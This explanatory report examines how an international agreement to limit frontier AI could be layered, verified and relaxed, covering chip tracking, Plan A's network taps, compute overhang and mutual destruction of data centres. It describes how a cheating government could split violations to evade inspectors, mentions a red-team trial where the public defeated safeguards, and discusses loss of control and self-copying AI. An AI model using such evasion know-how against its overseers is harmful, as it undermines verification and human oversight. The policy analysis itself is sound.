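Undeclared chips can greatly reduce this detection rate. Suppose the four checks are power meters, network records, repeated computations and interviews with data centre staff, all at declared sites. None of them would detect a run on chips that inspectors don't know about. If 30% of violations used hidden chips, the four checks would catch only about 66% of all violations. But a government that wants to avoid detection and has enough hidden chips will use them every time, so these checks will catch none of its violations.

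Baker and colleagues state this as a general rule. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden data centres exist. A cheat needs to defeat only one of these efforts and will choose the weakest, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance that the weakest effort succeeds. A fifth check at declared sites would raise detection there from 94% to 97% but would not help find hidden chips. Governments would gain more by improving chip tracking or intelligence work.

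A government could also split a violation between hidden chips and unexplained computing time at declared sites, keeping each part small enough to go undetected. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting the limit for each part at half the overall limit. Inspectors would then have to detect smaller violations everywhere.

### Which layers are useful alone

Governments could spread out the costs by adopting a few layers at a time, as long as the early ones are useful without the rest. An appendix to the draft treaty describes six stages, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The table lists the main measures in the first four stages, with a judgement of how well each would work alone.

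| Measure | Stage | Useful alone? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | 1 | Yes. It also helps to enforce export controls. | Records from chipmakers and sellers |
| Research on verification | 1 | Yes. It makes later agreements cheaper. | Funding and data centres for tests |
| Promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets | 1 | Somewhat | Ability to identify an attacker |
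| Secure channel between senior officials | 2 | Yes. It reduces the risk of misreading a sudden advance. | Willingness to use it |
| Advance notice of large training runs | 2 | Somewhat. It reassures a rival only if the notices are complete. | Chip tracking |
| Checks on chip use | Tested in 3 | Little | Knowing where the chips are, and a rule to enforce |
| Ban on large training runs | Negotiated in 3, in force in 4 | Little | Chip tracking, checks on chip use and research restrictions |
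| Research restrictions | Negotiated in 3, in force in 4 | Somewhat | Access to researchers, and code reviews at monitored sites |

Most of the measures that work on their own come in the first two stages. The training ban, the consolidation of chips and the research restrictions all take effect in the fourth, so governments would still have to accept the most demanding commitments as a package. The last two stages cover how to use the time gained and, eventually, how to build superintelligence safely.

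Negotiators could also sign one narrow agreement first. Harack and colleagues argue that strict control of even one step between chipmaking and use can make the later steps easier to govern. For instance, controls on chips affect who can reach a given level of AI ability. Negotiators could start with the most advanced chips and add older ones later. Belfield would have inspectors visit only the largest clusters.

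Some preparation makes sense before any agreement is reached. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes measures that have low costs or clear benefits even if AI never automates AI research. Verification research is one of its seven areas. The AI Futures Project welcomes work on plans that are less desirable than Plan A but easier to carry out.

The better choice depends partly on how likely governments are to sign each agreement. In an invented example, suppose the four-layer agreement above would deliver its full intended benefit if it held, while a single-layer agreement would deliver 30% of that benefit and have a 90% chance of holding. If governments were sure to sign whichever one they were offered, the four-layer agreement would have the higher expected benefit, 0.66 of the full amount against 0.27. But if they had a 20% chance of signing the four-layer agreement and an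 80% chance of signing the single-layer one, the expected benefits would be about 0.13 and 0.22.

Scher and colleagues would dispute the 30%, because they expect that if an agreement regulates only compute or only research, AI will keep improving through the other. If they are right, a narrow agreement might do almost nothing to prevent loss of control, although it could still slow the spread of chips to non-parties.

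Starting small also takes time. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not agree on its model for inspections until thirteen years after its founding. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year for that long, a fixed training cap would weaken by a factor of about 1.6 million. More chips would also spread to unmonitored sites while governments negotiated the next step.

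### The argument over surveillance

The AI Futures Project's Plan A started an argument in July 2026 about how much power such rules would give governments. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection was that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to slow it down. Some people who do expect it soon also objected.

One of them wrote that the plan's network taps would make it technically easy for governments to read almost everything people do with AI, which by the 2030s could include running a business or planning a political campaign. The plan would let some services delete users' conversations immediately, but by the critic's account it guarantees this for at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and allows up to 100 billion, a million times as many, without that protection. The plan would also ban new open-weight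 models, so people couldn't avoid the taps by running an advanced model themselves. The critic expected governments to drop the privacy rules and keep the taps.

Astral Codex Ten replied that the chip rules resemble American controls on drugs such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections while nearly everyone else carries on as before. It roughly guesses that the rules would move chipmaking from average to about the 95th percentile of American industries by how heavily they are regulated. It also points out that the Trump administration had already required chipmakers to check their customers' identities, and that OpenAI staff already review some alarming conversations. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, worked on Plan A, according to *AI #176 Part 2*, so his defence is not independent.

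Astral Codex Ten concedes that the ban on new open-weight models is a real drawback. It also expects that governments might have to tax phones and laptops if factories start making far more of them. By the plan's estimate, training a single frontier model would require linking 5–10% of today's phones and computers, so governments could leave existing devices alone.

The comparison with drugs is convincing for the chip register, which records who owns a chip, but much weaker for the network taps, which can record what people ask. A government can already demand stored conversations from a company, but it needs the company's cooperation or a legal order. It would need these less if it had direct access to the data centre. The privacy risk therefore comes mostly from the layer that checks what chips do. Verification tools that report only whether a rule was broken would reduce this risk, if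 engineers can make them work.

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, objected more broadly that Plan A would give governments tools for repression, and that its verification system is designed to catch countries that break the deal, not governments that abuse their powers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American government can already look inside data centres, take control of companies under emergency powers and block models with export controls. It says the taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what only the American government can see now.

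That reply assumes that governments would keep the publication rules as well as the taps. In the discussion, one author accepted that Plan A involves governments more than the present system does, and that for anyone who expects this to go badly, "that is a genuine downside of Plan A". The author added that the plan tries to limit central control by using tradable permits where possible.

Scher and colleagues also concede that officials could misuse centralised chips and lists of researchers under their draft. They consider an AI race worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. As safeguards, they propose narrow powers, openness and shared control between countries. Baker and colleagues add that several parties should have to approve any use of a device that can shut chips down.

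### Whether both governments would sign

Krier also thought the plan lacked a good explanation of why China would agree. The reply was that China's present position is terrible, and that its leaders will realise this as AI improves and the United States stays ahead. The critic of the network taps doubted both claims, because the American lead in AI is only about eight months, China leads in many other industries, and its leaders may not believe that a gap of a few months could be decisive.

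One of the plan's authors conceded that China would have much less reason to want the deal if it caught up or didn't see the danger of being behind. But the United States would then have more reason to want it. So an agreement is most likely when both governments are unsure who would win, and nobody can schedule negotiations for when that happens.

The same critic noted that Plan A describes in detail how governments would detect dangerous work and destroy each other's computing power, but hardly mentions how they would try to settle a dispute first. Suppose Chinese officials consider an American training method unsafe and the Americans disagree. In the plan's scenario, a majority of countries, weighted by bargaining power, would decide. A government might refuse to put a large part of its economy at risk under such a loose procedure. The author replied that the team had debated how much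 structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better procedure, and still preferred openness and bargaining to the present situation. Adding layers makes this gap more serious, because the parties would have more kinds of dispute to settle.

*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can stop training runs, revoke licences or dissolve companies. But a researcher who examined how the plan would work in China's political system concluded that regulators there would face pressure from the central government, local officials and the companies themselves. A city government that sees an AI company as its champion might delay inspections or help the company write a reassuring safety report.

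The researcher cites China's clean air campaign of 2013–2017, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The researcher suggests copying China's civil nuclear industry, where regulators work within party-led ministries but the IAEA also inspects. A treaty would then require regulators to be competent and subject to outside checks, instead of politically independent.

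The reported pause in the Megaspeed investigation suggests that American regulators are susceptible to pressure too. Layers that depend on a national regulator's judgement, such as licences and safety cases, are more exposed to it than a chip count that foreign inspectors can repeat.

### What monitoring would cost in money

Nobody appears to have published a budget for monitoring a whole layered agreement, or an estimate of how many inspectors it would need. The available figures are scattered and cover only parts of such an agreement.

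Scher and Thiergart say that equipment to recognise what chips are doing could be "somewhat expensive" and take months to years to mass-produce, but they give no figure. Cankaya estimates that physically isolating the computers that recheck a developer's work, so that they can't leak the developer's secrets, would cost less than 1% of the data centre's price. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by "a few percent".

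Rechecking also works best if the developer's software gives exactly the same result each time. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that this slows its work by 5%, while DeepSeek reports very little slowdown. Across OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a 5% slowdown would lose the work of 87,000 chips, which would cost about $2.7 billion to replace at 2025 prices.

Governments might also pay people to hand over chips, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Buying the roughly one million chips that researchers may be unable to trace would cost about $31 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, though many of those chips are older and worth less.

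Investigators are cheap by comparison. A monthly investigation at each of three companies would cost about $14 million a year, plus wages, if each investigation used as much AI access as METR used in its six days at OpenAI.

Companies have objected to much smaller burdens. In 2025, trade groups called the proposed Chip Security Act "burdensome", and a House committee considered replacing its continuous location checks with periodic ones, according to Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. That bill would add only one layer and wouldn't require anyone to stop using a chip.

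## When does reducing one risk make another worse?

An agreement can cost money and reduce privacy. It can also reduce safety, because a rule that makes one kind of harm less likely can make another more likely. The table shows the main cases.

| Rule | Regulated object | What it helps with | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap training while factories keep making chips | Training runs | Slowing the race now | A later race, if the agreement ends |
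| Deny chips to a rival | Chips | Limiting proliferation | The rival's willingness to sign a slowdown |
| Make developers publish their research | Research | Verification and preventing loss of control | Proliferation |
| Keep the strongest models internal | Weights | Preventing misuse | Loss of control, because outsiders can't examine the models |
| Make developers use most of their chips for customers | Developers | Slowing the race | Misuse and distillation |
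| Allow only a few sites and developers | Facilities, developers | Monitoring | Concentration of power, and theft |

### Chips that accumulate under a training cap

If a developer quadruples its chips every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, it will have 64 times as many after three years under a training cap. On the day the agreement ends, it could use this whole stock of chips, called a *compute overhang*, to finish a training run in about 38 hours instead of the 100 days it would have taken at signing.

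The extra chips could also run more AI researchers. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, applies this to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which restricts algorithms but lets compute grow. In the plan's scenario, world compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an *intelligence explosion*, a burst of recursive self-improvement, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 5² = 25 times as fast as in 2030, so what would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, and the same progress would take about 14 hours.

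Unused methods would accumulate too. A government that broke the deal could start using all the published algorithms that the parties had banned.

Forethought points out that this matters less to people who already expect the race to end badly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. For a rough calculation using that estimate, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the deal holds. If the risk without a deal is 10%, the deal helps only if the risk in a race after a breakdown is below 15%. If the risk without a deal is 75%, the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure, the deal helps even if a breakdown makes catastrophe certain, because the total risk is then 52.5%.

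### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A addresses this problem by letting each side destroy the chips that the other has added since signing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, describes two ways to do this in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Engineers could design American chips to stop working unless they keep receiving codes from China, and Chinese chips to depend on codes from the United States. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, or both could choose other willing countries. If the deal collapsed, each government could move to seize the other's sites, and the staff there would presumably destroy the chips before leaving, so nobody would have to fire missiles at a data centre outside Washington.

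Each country would also keep a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. Both would then return roughly to where they started.

A forerunner of this idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed as a form of deterrence. A state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Under Plan A, states would instead agree to make the data centres vulnerable to sabotage.

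The threat has to work very quickly. If monitors need several days to detect a violation, a two-week intelligence explosion may be well under way. The violator could copy its model weights and new methods elsewhere before losing its data centres, or send troops to defend them. To speed up detection, Kokotajlo would have companies publish records of their research almost as it happens, so rivals would notice a dangerous project much sooner than auditors who visit once a month.

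Forethought worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation, which discourages attacks under nuclear deterrence, would here discourage enforcement. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own and fall further behind. In the plan's 2040 scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, but their shares of the cold storage are 80% and 8%. Destroying everything outside cold storage would therefore increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one. To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and both sides would lose most of their physical economies.

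Governments may not agree that a violation has happened, either. One critic of the plan by Kokotajlo and colleagues notes that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might argue for days over whether an intelligence explosion has begun. A government could also use the threat for other reasons. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, it might gain from destroying both countries' chips.

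Kokotajlo wants the cost to be high so that nobody destroys data centres over a tariff. But he concedes that a government could call the others' bluff. In his example, a new American president lets companies begin recursive self-improvement after some real progress on alignment, and other governments are worried, but not enough to wreck their economies. Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present race, because researchers would have had several more years to study the systems. This defence is reasonable if the other governments judge the danger correctly, but much weaker if they don't, and Kokotajlo says bad decisions by regulators are his main concern.

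Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres automatically. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could cause an economic disaster.

A simpler way to reduce the overhang is to stop making chips. Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new chip factories and data centres, while software improves slowly. If that deal broke down, governments would have to build the hardware before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but sees two disadvantages: nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and without more chips, developers would struggle to use safer designs that need, say, ten times as much compute. Forethought replies that governments could add chips later if more proved useful, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. This seems a good reason to limit production first,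 at least until somebody has shown that both sides could destroy a large stock quickly.

### Denying chips to a country whose signature matters

American export controls limit China's computing power, but an AI slowdown also requires China's agreement. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to use the threat of throttling China's AI development to get a deal that slows both countries.

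The threat has force because Chinese chipmakers can't yet replace foreign chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* also argues that a country that is losing would be better off with an enforced tie.

But denying chips to China also changes what the United States wants. Suppose, for illustration, that a continued race has a 40% chance of ending in a catastrophe for both countries. If there is no catastrophe, the United States wins 70% of the time when China can buy chips and 90% when it can't.

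| Outcome of a continued race | China can buy chips | China can't buy chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States wins | 42% | 54% |
| China wins | 18% | 6% |
| Catastrophe for both | 40% | 40% |

Suppose an agreement would prevent the catastrophe and give each country an equal chance of leading afterwards. If each government cares only about its own chance of winning, China would sign whether or not it could buy chips, but it would gain more from signing if it couldn't. The United States would sign only if China could buy chips, because the agreement would then raise the American chance of winning from 42% to 50%. If China couldn't buy them, signing would lower that chance from 54% to 50%. Denying China chips is therefore useful leverage only if American leaders are willing to give up part of the advantage it brings, perhaps because they fear catastrophe.

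Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that export controls have probably made cooperation less likely. He worries more about smuggling than resentment. The Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips are, so it might be unable to prove that it had declared everything, even if both governments wanted a deal. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. Rhodium Group expects American policy to fall between strict enforcement and a more transactional approach to China. That could leave many smuggled chips in China while giving the United States only part of the leverage it wants from the controls.

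China can also resist the pressure. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reported in June that American regulators had approved sales of advanced chips to some Chinese companies, but that Chinese authorities had not let domestic AI companies buy them. An offer of chips is worth less to a government that wants its companies to buy Chinese ones, though the companies rent many chips abroad, which suggests that they still want American hardware. China can retaliate too. Bresnick's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) says that Beijing's controls on rare earth exports frightened Washington into seeking a détente over technology. Stanciuc reported that China's suspension of those controls was due to expire on 10 November 2026.

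Martin and Kelly (2026) start from a different point than Goldstein and Salib. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If they are right, the two governments mainly need proof of each other's restraint, and pressure that leads people to hide chips makes that proof harder to provide.

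The two governments left export controls out of their September 2026 talks. This may protect the AI dialogue from a trade dispute, but it also prevents negotiators from offering chips in return for limits on training.

Such an offer would carry its own risk. Under Plan A, China would nearly catch up with the United States in computing power and could use all the published algorithms. Forethought warns that China would then be in a much stronger position if the deal failed. The United States could reduce this risk by offering China revocable access to monitored data centres in other countries instead of shipping it the chips.

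### Publishing research without spreading it too far

Openness helps governments check one another, but it also helps others catch up in AI. RAND identifies 44 ways someone could obtain secret algorithmic insights, and warns in its full report that theft or leaks could let adversaries make years of AI progress in less time. An agreement that required publication would give them much of the same knowledge.

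*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares three arrangements. Under total transparency, companies publish nearly all their training code and algorithms but keep model weights secret. Under filtered transparency, auditors and researchers work in long-term isolation and send out redacted reports. Under algorithmic security, they are also isolated but can send out only an occasional yes-or-no signal.

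| Arrangement | Share of AI progress that covert projects could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 7% | 0% |

The middle column assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, which a covert project can exploit only by stealing the weights. Under total transparency, 67% of the first half and 10% of the second would leak:

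0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.385.

(The original table labels the 67% as progress "defended", but its totals add up only if this is the share that leaks.)

These are one person's rough estimates, but they can help with the choice. Moving from total to filtered transparency reduces leakage by 14 percentage points but loses 50 points of safety information. That is a poor trade if the main danger is regulators approving something unsafe, and a better one if the main danger is a secret state project. The same author puts the chance of a covert project overtaking the deal, or being on course to do so, at around 20%, and cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert 0.5% of the world's compute. That is about 100,000 of the 20.2 million chips Epoch AI counted.

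Criminals with few chips gain much less from published research than from published weights, so Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would still limit misuse. Forethought suggests making the research less useful to covert projects by favouring methods that work only at large scale and designing them for specialised hardware that such projects lack.

Publication also changes companies' incentives to innovate. If rivals can copy every improvement, a company gains less from racing ahead, but it also gains less from paying for safety research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* proposes large subsidies for alignment research, or temporary patents that let a company with a new safety technique deploy more capable models.

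### Who gets to use the strongest models

Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from renting it, although they may still steal it. But it also prevents customers, academics and rival companies from finding the model's faults. If the reports about unreleased models are accurate, some of the models that most need outside examination are the hardest for outsiders to access.

Secrecy also gives the developer's leaders an advantage over everyone else. Kokotajlo and colleagues fear that even if companies solve alignment, a tiny group might control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. The critic who objected to the surveillance in their plan still supports the plan's recommendation to limit the gap between internal and public models.

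An agreement could let outsiders examine a model without letting everyone use it. Assessors could work inside the company, and vetted researchers or hospitals could use the model before the public did. This would keep much of the protection against misuse, but a few dozen assessors will miss faults that millions of customers would find. It would also do little to spread the model's benefits.

Rules that make developers use most of their chips for customers create the opposite problem. Kokotajlo suggested to 80,000 Hours that companies use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and training, and guessed that this might slow progress by 25–50%. A developer with a million H100-equivalents that now uses half of them for research would have to move 300,000 to customers, increasing its capacity to serve them by 60%. Prices would fall, and the company would have more reason to accept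 customers it has doubts about to keep its chips in use.

The extra capacity alone matters little for distillation, which needs few answers compared with the number a large company produces. Looser customer checks would matter more. Slower research could reduce proliferation, because foreign companies would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason for slowing American companies first. The rule could therefore increase or reduce proliferation overall. Parties could limit proliferation by combining the rule with strict customer checks and letting companies meet their quota with older models.

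### Fewer sites and fewer developers

Inspectors can watch ten large data centres more easily than a thousand small ones. Thieves can also focus on those ten, though this doesn't always make theft more likely. Suppose a developer keeps copies of a model at 20 sites, each with an independent 1% chance of theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 18%. With two sites, it falls to 2%. Concentration would make theft more likely only if the risk at each remaining site rose to almost 10%. For model weights, having fewer sites is probably safer if the developer spends the savings on guarding them. But concentration makes a military attack more damaging, because an enemy could disable much of a country's computing power by hitting a few buildings.

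The danger to political freedom is harder to reduce. Officials who control a few sites can decide who may use a technology that much of the economy depends on. If the parties also allow only a few developers, citizens and smaller countries cannot get the technology elsewhere.

Plan A would let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders so that none could dominate the others. But more projects would then have enough chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion, which Forethought expects would make the pause less stable. Destroying compute would also become more complicated. If Europe caught up and built some of its data centres within reach of China, the United States would have to trust its main rival to destroy them.

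One participant in the plan's discussion argued that the governments and companies carrying out any such agreement would always gain by dropping the parts that protect everyone else. Public research and competition among many companies are meant to make this harder. For domestic law, Kokotajlo suggests letting the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversee the president's powers over AI. Such checks could prevent abuse of a concentrated system by one official, but not abuse that all the branches of government supported.

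### Deciding when to relax the limits

These conflicts arise again when the parties have to decide whether an agreement has achieved its purpose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None of them includes criteria for ending the whole treaty, and they mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

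Finke assumes an agreement that caps training compute and raises the cap when the parties meet a *relaxation condition*. To write a condition that accurately shows whether they have dealt with the risks, the parties would first have to agree on why they wanted the cap, and Finke calls the reason "multifaceted". One government may fear human extinction, while another worries more about engineered pandemics or unemployment.

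Suppose that after five years, researchers can show that new models reliably obey their overseers, but nobody can stop criminals from removing a model's safeguards. The parties would have met a condition for raising the cap based on loss of control, but not one based on misuse. A higher cap would be reasonable if loss of control were the only concern, but it would be dangerous given the risk of misuse. The table lists seven possible conditions, with Finke's rating and a weakness of each.

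| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limits stay | Medium | High | They may outlast the danger |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Developers can prepare for the end date |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | Others may dispute the reason |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Somebody could cause one to keep the limits |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | It could become very powerful |
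| Progress in safety research and society's preparations | High | Medium | No one knows how much is enough |
| A condition that the parties agree later | Not rated | Not rated | They may never agree |

Even a precise test can give misleading results. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

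Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If the stock of chips kept growing, the end of the five years could be a particularly dangerous time to start racing again, so the agreement would need a limit on chip production or a way to remove the overhang.

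A party could withdraw earlier after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, and the parties might need to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, which gives the other parties more time to react to a withdrawal but binds the departing state for longer while an outsider catches up.

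The parties could give each layer its own condition. They might allow developers to publish stronger models once safeguards survive repeated public attacks, and allow larger training runs once assessors can show that the resulting systems stay under control. But the layers would still affect one another, because larger runs would produce models more useful to criminals if someone steals them.

Finke suggests that limits on capability itself might not need conditions for relaxing them. For example, a ban on systems that can copy themselves without human help would restrict the danger directly, so the parties wouldn't have to loosen it as safer systems appeared. But nobody has yet defined such abilities precisely enough to prevent developers from exploiting the definition.
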